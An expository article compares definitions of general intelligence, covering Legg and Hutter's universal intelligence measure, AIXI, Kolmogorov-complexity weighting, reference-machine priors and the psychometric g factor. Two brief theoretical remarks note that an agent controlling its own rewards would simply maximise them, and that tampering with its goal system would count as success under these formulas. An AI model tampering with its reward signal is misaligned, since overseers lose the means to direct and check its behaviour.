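# Definitions of general intelligence: reward across environments and the psychometric general factor

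## What a definition of general intelligence is asked to do

General intelligence is mental ability that applies to many kinds of task, rather than skill at only one. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and psychologists often use the term for different things. In AI, *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This is a property of a single system, whether a person, a dog or a program. Psychologists who study mental tests often mean something that appears only when they compare people. People who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well on arithmetic and spatial puzzles, and psychologists account for much of this tendency with a single variable, the general factor or *g*.

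The term "general intelligence" covers two questions. One is how well an agent can achieve goals in many settings. The other is why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Only the first would make sense in a world with a single mind, because the second is about a pattern across people. The psychologist Arthur Jensen, a leading theorist of the general factor, *g*, wrote that *g* "could never have been discovered with N = 1", meaning from the study of one person.

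Borsboom and Dolan (2006), in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation*, quote Jensen's remark to argue against a theory that *g* evolved as a mechanism for solving new problems, such as how to cross a flooded river. They compare *g* to birth weight. Differences in birth weight may cause differences between people in health, athletic ability and chances of survival, but birth weight is a quantity on which people differ, not a mechanism inside each person. They argue that the same is true of *g*.

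The ambiguity matters for claims about machines. In September 2026 the AI company OpenAI said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may have arrived, or be imminent, with its model Astra. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, points out that AGI came several years earlier by some older definitions, and that by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Musser also separates generality from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman, but only at arithmetic, whereas the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate.

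### Agents, environments and reward

Legg and Hutter state their definition in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward. An *agent* is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. An *environment* is whatever turns those actions into the next observation and reward. A *reward* is a number that the environment sends at each step to show how well the agent is doing. The agent's *policy* is the rule that determines its next action, or a probability for each possible action, from everything that has happened so far. How the agent works inside does not matter, so a human typing on a keyboard can be an agent, and so can a program.

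Their example is a guessing game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before the coins settle the player guesses whether none, one or two heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins, and a wrong one wins nothing. The player is the agent and the guess is its action. The environment is the coins and whoever tosses them and pays out. The observation is how the coins land, and the reward is $1 or $0.

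The *expected value* of a guess is the sum of each possible reward times its probability. Two fair coins show exactly one head half the time, so guessing "one" is worth 50 cents a round, while "none" and "two" are worth 25 cents each. If each coin instead lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of rounds and one head in 32%, so the best guess becomes "two". The table gives the expected winnings per round of three policies. The learner keeps count of past tosses, and its figures are the winnings it approaches as it sees more of them.

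| Policy | Fair coins | Coins 80% heads | Coins 80% tails | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess one head | 50¢ | 32¢ | 32¢ | 38¢ |
| Always guess two heads | 25¢ | 64¢ | 4¢ | 31¢ |
| Learn from past tosses | 50¢ | 64¢ | 64¢ | 59¢ |

In each column, some policy that learns nothing does as well as the learner. With tails-heavy coins, for example, that policy is always guessing none. The learner's advantage appears only across the range, which is why the definition includes the range.

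The goal is also part of the environment. If the game rewarded wrong guesses, the agent would have a different goal, even with the same coins. Legg and Hutter put the goal there because they could not assume that an agent understands language. Animal trainers have the same problem and use food as a reward. But when an agent does badly, the tester cannot easily tell whether it failed to solve the task or failed to find out what the task was.

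Legg and Hutter use expected reward, not the reward an agent actually gets, because an intelligent choice can turn out badly. They imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. "Yes" wins the note and "No" loses it. Any sensible player will have learned to say "Yes" by the thirteenth note, but unknown to the player, saying "Yes" to that one gets them shot. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "No" and live, but nobody would call that the intelligent choice.

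A definition must also set the number of steps over which reward is counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step, while another explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps, the first agent has a total of 90 and the second has 36. The second pulls ahead only after step 640.

### Variance and correlation

The psychologists' question needs different tools. Here are invented scores for five people on three tests. The average on every test is 6.

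| Person | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Figure puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Chi | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Dov | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Eve | 10 | 7 | 7 |

*Variance* measures how spread out scores are. It is the average of the squared distances between each person's score and the average score. Vocabulary has a variance of 8, and the other two tests each have a variance of 4. *Correlation* measures whether people who score above average on one test also tend to score above average on another. To calculate it, we multiply each person's distances from the two averages, keeping the signs, and average the products. We then divide by the square root of the product of the two variances, so the result lies between −1 and 1. For vocabulary and arithmetic, the average product is 4, so the correlation is 4/√(8 × 4), or about 0.71. The square of a correlation is the share of the variance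 in one test that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, which is one half here.

The other two correlations are 0.64 (vocabulary and puzzles) and 0.35 (arithmetic and puzzles). All three are positive. When psychologists find this pattern across a collection of tests, they call it the *positive manifold*. They use *factor analysis*, a family of statistical methods, to derive *g* from it.

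If all five people scored ten points higher on every test, everyone would have improved greatly, but the correlations would be unchanged. If the five were replaced with identical copies of Eve, the variance would be zero and the correlations would be undefined, however able Eve was. Correlations measure only how differences on one test go with differences on another, not how well anyone does.

They also need not describe how any one person's mind works. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, had 101 adults aged 20 to 31 complete nine tasks of memory and mental speed on about 100 days each. For each participant, they computed how the tasks correlated across days, such as whether the person recalled more words than usual on days when they compared strings of digits faster than usual. These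 patterns varied from person to person and differed sharply from the pattern between people, with a much weaker general factor. The researchers then removed slow trends, such as gains from practice, and used the between-person correlations to predict a participant's score on one task from their scores on the other eight that day. For almost all the tasks, these predictions were no better than guessing the participant's own average. Day-to-day swings may have causes of their own, such as motivation, so the finding does not undermine *g* as a description of how people differ, but it does count against using *g* to describe how an individual mind is organized.

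### Definitions and tests

Legg and Hutter separate the definition of a thing from a test for it, using randomness as their model. Mathematicians define an infinite sequence as random if it has no regularity that would allow significant compression. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so people run a finite number of statistical tests. A sequence can pass them all and still have a pattern. For example, the digits of π pass the usual tests, but a short program can print them. If mathematicians had defined randomness as passing a particular list of tests, anyone could build a patterned sequence that passed, and it would count as random. Legg and Hutter conclude that one should define the concept as cleanly as possible and then look for better tests. They accept that nobody can compute the exact value of their own measure, which adds up expected reward over all computable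 environments and gives simpler ones more weight.

In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote, "Intelligence is what the tests test." The journalist Walter Lippmann had criticized the tests a year earlier in the same magazine, *The New Republic*, in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922). He complained that an intelligence test is nothing like a foot rule, because people know how to isolate length but nobody has managed to define intelligence. On his account, testers guess at suitable puzzles and keep those that about 60% of children of a given age can do.

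Boring offered his definition as a narrow starting point, to serve until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it, though people often treat it as a joke or as circular. He wished psychologists had picked a more technical word than "intelligence". He based the definition on several regularities in test scores. People who retake a test score about the same, and they rank in roughly the same order on a different test. Single tests of arithmetic or verbal relations correlate with each other less well than one whole battery of tests does with another. Boring explained this by proposing that each single test draws on both a common factor and a special ability, and that the special abilities cancel out in the total. He took a correlation of 60% to mean that a capacity was 60% intelligence, whereas by the modern calculation above, the shared variance would be 36%. He did not think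 the common factor was all of the mind, because the army had competent surgeons who scored low.

A definition of this kind is always measurable because it starts from a measurement. But, like a definition of randomness by a list of tests, it can be satisfied by something built only to pass the tests. Legg and Hutter (2007) observe in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* that an intelligence test relies on the assumption that the test-taker is not just a collection of routines, each written for one type of question. This assumption is safe for a human or even an ape, but a program made of such routines could earn a respectable IQ (intelligence quotient, a score scaled so that the average is 100) and be nearly useless at everything else.

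Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014) defend Boring's definition in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*. They consider the possibility that no single underlying variable produces the positive manifold. In that case, *g* is an index like the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which summarises share prices but does not drive the economy. Tests would have no underlying variable to mismeasure, and the best test would be the one that best predicted success at school or work. If a common cause does exist, a test is only evidence about it, and Boring's definition wrongly equates the evidence with the cause. A definition cannot settle whether such a cause exists, because that depends on facts about people.

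### Coverage and adequacy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes stipulative, descriptive and explicative definitions. A stipulative definition gives a word a meaning regardless of earlier usage, so it cannot be wrong. A descriptive definition must fit existing usage. An explicative definition keeps the central uses of a word and departs from the rest where that serves a purpose. Legg and Hutter's proposal is most naturally read as an explication. They collected ten definitions, mostly by psychologists, and made precise what these had in common, which was an individual, a goal, and an environment the individual does not fully know in advance. An explication fails if it loses the word's central uses, either by leaving things out or by misjudging what it includes.

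*Coverage* is the range of systems and abilities to which a definition applies. Legg and Hutter want a measure that works for anything from a fly to a learning algorithm, and from very low intelligence to superhuman, without using humans as the standard. A definition with wide coverage would apply to animals, to machines, and to an individual with no comparison group. IQ does badly on the last of these because it scores a person relative to other people. Animal studies usually have small samples, and tests devised by humans can favour human senses (rats learn some relationships far more easily by smell). For machines, it is unclear what the comparison group would be, and its average would shift with every advance in technology. Coverage also includes whether anyone can measure or at least roughly estimate the quantity, since a definition that applies only in principle is of little use.

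A definition is *adequate* if it ranks clear cases correctly and for the right reason. For example, it should rank a learner that adapts to many games above one that guesses at random. Philosophers also test definitions against possible cases, which are harder than actual ones. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a stored table. The table would be far too large to build, but the machine may still be a possible counterexample to a definition based on behaviour. Legg and Hutter answer that a system able to succeed across a huge range of environments has what they care about, even if it uses a table. A reader who finds that absurd will think their definition gives the right ranking for the wrong reason.

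A definition is also less adequate if its ranking depends on an arbitrary choice. In the coin game, "always guess one" beats "always guess two" by 38 cents to 31 when the three environments count equally. If the heads-heavy coins count for 70% and the other two environments for 15% each, "always guess two" wins by 49 cents to 35. The learner ranks first under both weightings, so some comparisons are less sensitive to the weighting than others.

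How tasks are grouped can matter as much as how they are weighted. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) describes two agents that attempt six tasks of four items each and get the same average score, 0.625. One scores something on every task, while the other fails two tasks completely, so the first looks more general. But when the same 24 items are grouped by subject, the first agent gets everything wrong in one of the four subjects. When they are arranged by difficulty, the second agent is reliable on the easy items and its scores fall sharply as the items get harder. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore count an agent as fully general if it handles all tasks up to some level of difficulty, however low. This allows a single agent's generality to be scored without comparing it to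 a population, though someone still has to decide what makes one task harder than another.

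## Intelligence as expected reward across all computable environments

Legg and Hutter developed their measure by condensing a set of expert definitions into one sentence and then replacing each phrase with a mathematical expression. The resulting formula is short, but each symbol reflects a choice that someone else might have made differently.

### From ten definitions to one

Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test, described intelligence as "the faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances". The psychologist Walter Bingham called it "the ability of an organism to solve new problems". Robert Sternberg defines it as skill in getting whatever you want from life, which might be good grades for one person and a basketball career for another. Dean Simonton described it as a cluster of abilities that lead to success in a wide range of environments.

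In each case an individual deals with something outside itself and tries to achieve a goal. Sternberg's examples show that the goal varies, so the definition does not specify one. The stress on new problems means that success at one familiar task is not enough, so the definition requires a wide range of environments.

Legg and Hutter grouped these ten definitions because they saw a similar perspective in them, so the agreement is partly a product of the selection. Other definitions list abilities, such as the reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning mentioned in a statement signed by 52 experts. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of such abilities, and allow that another kind of agent might get the same effect from abilities that humans lack. They also reject definitions that require an agent to make good use of limited time or computing power. They argue that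 if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) places their definition among those that have come closest to a consensus among researchers.

### Total reward

In the formal version, the environment and the agent take turns, producing a history of observations, rewards and actions, o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂…. The agent's policy, π, can depend on the whole history so far. So can the environment, μ, which gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. An environment can therefore reward the agent at step 1,000 for something it did at step 1. Many standard reinforcement learning methods assume that only the current situation matters, but this definition does not.

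Adding up the rewards is a problem because an agent that earns 0.9 at every step forever has an infinite total. The usual solution is *discounting*, which multiplies a reward i steps away by γⁱ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and about 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away. An agent with this discount rate effectively plans about 20 steps ahead. But for any horizon, some task needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too little for chess. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition of intelligence that didn't depend on γ. They considered dividing the reward at step i by i², which makes an agent look further ahead as it gets older, but chose the simpler solution of admitting only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. The *value* of a policy in an environment,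 V(π, μ), is then its expected total reward, a number between 0 and 1.

The bound lets each environment determine how reward is spread over time, and so how much patience matters there. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes this as delegating discounting to the environments. For example, one version of the coin-guessing game might pay $1/2 for a correct guess in the first round, $1/4 in the second, $1/8 in the third, and so on, so that half the money is at stake before the player has seen a toss. Another might pay a tenth of a cent per correct guess for 1,000 rounds and then stop, which leaves plenty of time to learn. Both versions satisfy the bound, so how much patience matters to an agent's score depends on how much weight each kind of environment gets.

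A designer can easily make a game that respects this limit, but the universe does not issue rewards. When someone touches a hot stove, the stove supplies the heat and the person's nervous system turns it into pain. This suggests that reward may belong inside the agent. Legg and Hutter accept that reward is an interpretation of the state of the environment, and that in humans this interpretation is internal. But they argue that if an agent completely controlled its rewards, the perfect agent would always give itself the maximum, much as a person might take drugs. They say that a more accurate framework would have a third part, a goal system that monitors the environment and issues the rewards. For simplicity, they treat this goal system as part of the environment.

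In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2021) defines pragmatic general intelligence, which weights goals and environments separately, though a goal's weight can depend on the environment. It counts reward only over periods that suit the goal. Separate weights make it easy to ask how an agent would do with a different goal in the same environment, but someone has to supply both sets. Goertzel also offers a version that divides reward by the computing resources used, which would rank a clever rat above a human. Legg and Hutter lose little mathematically by merging goals and environments, since each pairing of the two can count as one environment in their sum. Under either approach, an agent that found a way to tamper with its goal system would count as successful.

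### Computable environments

The widest class of environments would include every way of assigning probabilities to observations and rewards. Legg and Hutter reject this class because some of its environments have no finite description, so no computer could test an agent in them. Most would also have very little structure for an agent to learn. Legg and Hutter therefore require that a program can calculate the environment's probabilities. This still leaves infinitely many environments, with no upper limit on their complexity. The environments can also be random. For example, a very short program can assign a probability of one half to heads on each toss of a fair coin, even though it cannot predict the tosses.

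Some people object that the universe may not be computable, for instance because they think free will rules it out. Legg and Hutter reply that no law of standard physics is incomputable in the relevant sense. Chaotic and quantum systems can be extremely hard to calculate, but a computer with enough time could calculate them. If physicists discovered an incomputable process, it would probably lead to a new model of computation, and the definition could be revised to use it. Even without that revision, computable approximations of the universe would remain very accurate in a huge range of situations, so an agent that coped with computable environments would probably still do well.

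*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, calls the computability of physical processes a widely accepted conjecture. It also notes a dissenter, the physicist Roger Penrose, who has proposed that understanding consciousness may require new and possibly incomputable physics. The reply about approximations is the most useful of the three because it could hold even if Penrose is right.

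### Kolmogorov complexity and the weights

There are infinitely many environments, so if they all had the same weight, the weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. The answer 10 counts as correct because the rule behind it is simpler. Legg and Hutter conclude that using Occam's razor well is part of intelligence, and that a measure of intelligence should, on average, reward agents for doing so.

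To make "simple" exact, they use *Kolmogorov complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on a fixed universal computer, the *reference machine*:

K(x) = min { length of p : the reference machine prints x when it runs p }

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print 0 in a loop. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter than n bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. Changing the reference machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, though this can be enough to change how agents rank.

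No program can calculate K for every string. Proving that a given program is the shortest one that prints a string requires ruling out all the shorter programs. Some of those may still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever stop and print the string.

Complexity is defined for strings, so Legg and Hutter number the environments on a list and use the complexity of each environment's number. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains that no program can list all the computable probability distributions and nothing else. The standard theory therefore uses a larger class that a program can list, which includes some distributions whose probabilities add up to less than 1. The definition of intelligence can exclude the extra entries.

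The weight of an environment is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit of complexity halves it. The weights add up to at most 1 because the reference machine accepts only programs that are not the beginning of any other program. If each bit is chosen by tossing a fair coin, the chance of getting a particular program of n bits is 2⁻ⁿ. One series of tosses can never produce two different programs, so the chances of all the programs add up to at most 1, a result known as Kraft's inequality. The weight depends on the length of the environment's shortest description, not on how hard it is to earn reward there.

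### The formula

The *universal intelligence* of a policy π, written Υ(π) with the Greek letter upsilon, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

Here E is the set of computable environments whose total reward is at most 1. The sum over E stands for the "wide range of environments", V for the ability to achieve goals, and the weight for Occam's razor. Since V and the total of the weights are both at most 1, Υ lies between 0 and 1.

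Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 10 bits, and the third was chess. A simple learner does fairly well in the first two but earns nothing at chess, while a chess specialist plays perfectly but earns nothing in the other two environments.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Learner's value | Specialist's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0 |
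| B | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1024 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.175 | about 0.001 |

The learner's total is 0.6/4 + 0.4/16 = 0.175, which is 179 times the specialist's. Perfect chess adds as much to the total as raising the learner's value in environment A from 0.6 to 0.604.

Legg and Hutter's example of a specialist is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers had reworked it. The formula gives Deep Blue a very low score. Its real score would be far lower than the one in the table, because describing chess on an ordinary computer takes far more than ten bits. If the description took 1,000 bits, the weight would have about 300 zeros after the decimal point.

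The same arithmetic applies to every complex skill. Running a hospital well would add even less to the score than playing chess well, because a hospital takes longer to describe. A score close to the maximum implies reasonable performance in many complex environments, as Legg and Hutter say, because there are so many of them that their small weights add up, but we can infer almost nothing from it about performance in any particular one.

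### A ladder of agents

Legg and Hutter check the formula against simple agents whose ranking by intelligence seems clear. They cannot calculate the agents' scores, so they reason about which kinds of environment each agent can exploit.

An agent that acts at random ranks lowest. It earns something in environments that give reward whatever the agent does, but it cannot use even the simplest pattern. Deep Blue also misses trivial patterns outside chess, so it ranks below the next agent, a basic learner. The learner keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. It takes the action with the highest expected reward at the next step 90% of the time, and otherwise it acts at random. Almost every environment has some structure that such an agent can use.

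The basic learner fails in an environment that rewards alternation. The agent can go up or down, sees nothing, and receives a reward of 2⁻ᵏ at step k if its last action differed from the one before. The basic learner cannot learn to alternate because its table does not record its previous action, and neither "up" nor "down" is better in itself. A learner whose table covers the last two actions, observations and rewards can learn the pattern, so it ranks higher.

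Even the learner with memory fails in an environment modelled on a playground slide. At the bottom, the agent can rest for a reward of 2⁻ᵏ⁻⁴ or climb for no reward. Once at the top, it slides down at the next step whatever it does, and receives a reward of 2⁻ᵏ. Over two steps, climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting twice. But an agent that considers only the next reward sees a small reward for resting and none for climbing, so it stays at the bottom apart from the occasional random climb. An agent that adds up its estimates of the next two rewards will climb, so this two-step planner ranks highest of the five agents.

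These rankings are plausible, but the argument for them is less rigorous than it looks. An agent that alternates from the start earns a total reward of 1/4, and less than half a percent of that comes after step 10. A learner that takes ten steps to discover the pattern therefore gains almost nothing from it. Its advantage has to come from similar environments that spread their rewards over more steps. A longer memory also slows learning, because a bigger table takes longer to fill. The basic learner may find the best action sooner in environments where only the latest observation matters. Legg and Hutter claim only that the more flexible agent does better "in general", and they acknowledge that comparisons between more complex agents are usually hard to prove.

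### AIXI, the upper bound

The agent with the highest possible score is *AIXI*, which Hutter described before the universal intelligence measure existed. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about which environment it is in, and initially gives each one a probability in proportion to 2^(−K(μ)). After each observation and reward, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that hypothesis assigned to what just happened, and rescales the results. In the three-environment example, A starts out four times as probable as B. If AIXI then observes something that had a probability of 0.1 in A and 0.8 in B, B becomes twice as probable as A. To choose an action, AIXI considers every course of future actions, observations and rewards, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. It needs no separate rule for exploring because, as Genewein and colleagues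 explain, it tries things out when the information is likely to bring more reward later, and stops when it is sure enough.

A theorem by Alexander and colleagues helps to show why no agent can score higher than AIXI. They prove that, under mild conditions, a weighted average of an agent's performance over many environments equals its expected reward in one *mixture environment*. The mixture works as if one of the environments were picked at random at the start, with probabilities set by the weights, and the agent were not told which. Apart from a constant factor, an agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in this mixture, and AIXI is by definition the agent that maximizes this reward.

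AIXI's top rank is not independent evidence for the definition. Legg and Hutter say they derived their measure from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had designed to reflect the equations for AIXI. They also cite a proof that AIXI's performance approaches the best possible in any environment where a general agent can achieve this, which is better evidence that a high score goes with real ability. A program built for chess would still beat an AIXI that had never seen the game. Genewein and colleagues add that, for a fair comparison, a trained language model should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same training data, not one with no experience.

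Nobody can build AIXI, because it depends on K, which is not computable. Even if K were computable, planning would take far too long. Hutter devised a computable version, AIXI*tl*. Goertzel describes it as searching, at every step, through all programs up to a length *l* and a running time *t*. With a limit of 100 bits, there would be more than 10³⁰ strings to check. Researchers have found cleverer approximations, but Genewein and colleagues accept that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

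Nobody knows where humans fall on this scale. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments but say it is hard to know how they would do in more complex ones. Much of the human brain specializes in processing information from the human senses, and most computable environments produce nothing like that information. They wonder whether some machine learning algorithms might score about as well as a person, and say that finding out would require experiments. This uncertainty is awkward because they drew their definition from descriptions of human intelligence, and most people would first want to check how it ranks humans against machines. Genewein and colleagues still do not give a score for humans. They define human-level AI by the performance of a median person on most cognitive tasks, and use the universal measure only as a loose theoretical guide.

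### Agents inside their environments

The formula lets an environment affect an agent only through observations and rewards. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think that the game is simulating them. A real agent runs on hardware inside the world, where things can damage it or change its program. AIXI cannot represent this situation properly because all its hypotheses are computable and AIXI is not, so none of them contains AIXI itself or another agent like it.

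The most direct fix is for the agent to predict its own actions, observations and rewards as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this can fail in a very simple environment, where the reward just copies the agent's last action (1 for action 1, 0 for action 0). For some sequences of actions, the predictor never reliably learns this rule, although a person would see it at once. Their proof lets an adversary choose the actions, so they leave open whether an agent that chose its own actions would ever fail this way.

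Another approach uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, even programs that use the device themselves. It can answer at random when any definite answer would lead to a contradiction. An agent with this device can belong to the same class as the environments it considers. Kusum shows that a predictor using such an oracle learns rules that cover only part of a sequence, such as a rule that every second bit copies the bit before it. The direct repair can fail on this pattern.

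*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) replaces hypotheses about environments with hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent. The agent's own choices then become evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of a program play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Each copy can expect the other to choose as it does, so it has a reason to cooperate. An AIXI-style agent lacks this reason because it treats its choice as separate from the world.

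These revisions change the ideal agent more than the score of an ordinary program. A tester can keep a program separate from the test environment by using a fixed interface, and the formula still applies. It applies less well to a program running in the outside world, where its policy may change. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) treats such an agent as a computation that its environment carries out, and uses that environment as the reference machine, so what counts as simple depends on the agent's world.

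## Which environments count, and with what weight

Every weight in the universal intelligence formula depends on the reference machine, because an environment that takes few bits to describe on one computer may take many on another. The choice of machine hardly matters for Kolmogorov complexity because of the *invariance theorem*. Any universal computer can run programs written for another if it first reads a *compiler*, a program that translates between the two. If the compiler is 500 bits long, no string's complexity on the first machine can exceed its complexity on the second by more than 500 bits. This limit is the same for every string, so the difference is trivial for a string with a complexity of a billion bits.

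The choice of reference machine also matters little for prediction in the long run. *Solomonoff induction* weighs hypotheses as AIXI does, but only makes predictions. When it predicts a deterministic, computable sequence, the number of errors is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity. A different reference machine may add some errors, but the total is still finite, so the errors eventually stop.

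The intelligence score has no such protection, because complexity appears in it as an exponent. Ten extra bits cut an environment's weight about a thousandfold. In the earlier three-environment example, the complexities were 2, 4 and 10 bits. The simple learner scored 0.175 and the chess specialist scored 0.001. On another machine, chess might take 1 bit and the other two environments 3 and 5 bits.

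| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Learner's value | Specialist's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Chess | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.0875 | 0.5 |

The specialist now scores almost six times as much as the learner. No environment's complexity has changed by more than nine bits, so the reversal is consistent with the invariance theorem. A longer test would not undo the reversal, because the weights apply to the total reward from each environment, however many steps the agent takes to earn it.

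### Priors that mislead AIXI

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, worked out how much harm a bad reference machine can do. They first studied AIXI, whose *prior* (the probabilities it gives to environments before it has seen anything) comes from a reference machine. They used discounted rewards and a slightly larger class of environments than the original definition.

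Their *indifference prior* applies to an AIXI that maximizes reward over only its first m steps. Suppose it has two actions, 0 and 1. On the machine behind this prior, every program begins with a key of m bits, one for each step. Where the key has a 1, the environment receives the opposite of the agent's chosen action. All keys have the same length and therefore the same weight, so for every environment that rewards action 0 at step 5, an equally probable one rewards action 1. Nothing the agent learns at one step helps at the next, because each step has its own key bit. AIXI therefore expects the same reward from every policy, and its behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

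This construction is contrived because the machine has no programs of m bits or fewer and must be built for a particular agent lifetime. If the agent lives longer than that, the theorem no longer holds.

The *dogmatic prior* works without assuming a limited lifetime. It starts with any computable policy, such as "always choose action 0", called the dogma. One environment behaves just like AIXI's ordinary mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows the dogma. The first time the agent deviates, its reward drops to 0 and stays there forever, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. The dogmatic prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. Every computable environment still has some weight, so this is a legitimate universal prior.

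With ε = 0.01, the threatening environment starts out 100 times as probable as the ordinary mixture. While the agent obeys, the two predict exactly the same observations and rewards, so the probability of the threat stays at about 99% whatever the agent observes. Even if disobeying would earn the maximum value of 1 when the threat is false, its expected value is only about 0.0099. AIXI therefore obeys as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying, and it never finds out whether the threat is real, because only disobeying would show that.

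In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each bit predicted correctly, AIXI will stick to a dogma that gets one bit in three right. Its average reward is then 1/3, while an agent that guesses at random averages 1/2. With a row of slot machines, AIXI can keep pulling the same arm for as long as that arm gives some reward. It still learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, but it does not learn about actions it never takes.

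### What this does to the score

The lowest possible score belongs to an agent that minimizes its expected reward, which Leike and Hutter call AIXI's twin sister. Its score is slightly above zero because some environments give reward whatever the agent does. No computable policy matches this agent exactly, but one that stores a table of its actions for the first k steps can score as close to the minimum as we like, because discounting makes later rewards negligible when k is large enough. When this policy is the dogma, AIXI follows it and scores close to the minimum on the original machine.

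The same method also yields, for any computable policy and any margin, however small, a reference machine on which the policy scores within that margin of the maximum. "Do nothing" is a computable policy, so on some machine it counts as almost maximally intelligent.

Changing the measure's weights can also give AIXI a low score, even if AIXI stays the same. If almost all the weight goes to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever, AIXI scores close to 0, and any agent that takes a different first action scores close to 1. AIXI is thus certain to rank first only when the measure uses AIXI's own prior.

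Agents can be compared without weights by ranking one above another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This comparison cannot place any agent above any other, not even a good learner above one that does nothing. An agent that no other agent beats in this sense is *Pareto optimal*. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, and Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is. If two policies ever act differently, some computable environment leads them to the point where they first do so, then rewards one choice forever and punishes the other.

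### Proposed repairs

These theorems show that bad reference machines exist, but not that a careful tester would pick one. The obvious remedy is to find a *natural* reference machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to identify one by modeling random hops between universal machines, with a hop more likely when the compiler between two machines is short. The machines visited most often would be the natural ones if the hopping settled into a stable pattern, but Müller found that no stable pattern exists.

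A tester could instead require short compilers, in both directions, between the chosen machine and some standard one. This is effective against the indifference prior, since running the standard machine's programs on that prior's machine takes up to m extra bits, or about a million for a lifetime of a million steps. It is much less effective against the dogmatic prior, whose machine can run the standard machine's programs with a compiler of at most seven bits when ε = 0.01. The compiler in the other direction has to describe the dogma, but a dogma such as "do nothing" has a short description. A limit on compiler length therefore excludes complicated dogmas more readily than simple ones. Leike and Hutter also point out that someone must still choose the standard machine, so the requirement only moves the problem.

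Another proposal is to make the weights symmetric. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, pair each environment with a mirror image that has the same weight and reversed rewards. An agent that ignores its rewards, such as one that acts at random, then always scores at the midpoint of the scale. The chess specialist, for example, would play to win even in a version of chess that rewarded losing, so it would score 1 in one version and 0 in the other. This is an improvement, because an agent has to respond to what the environment rewards to score above the midpoint. But symmetry does not determine how much weight chess and its mirror image should have compared with any other pair.

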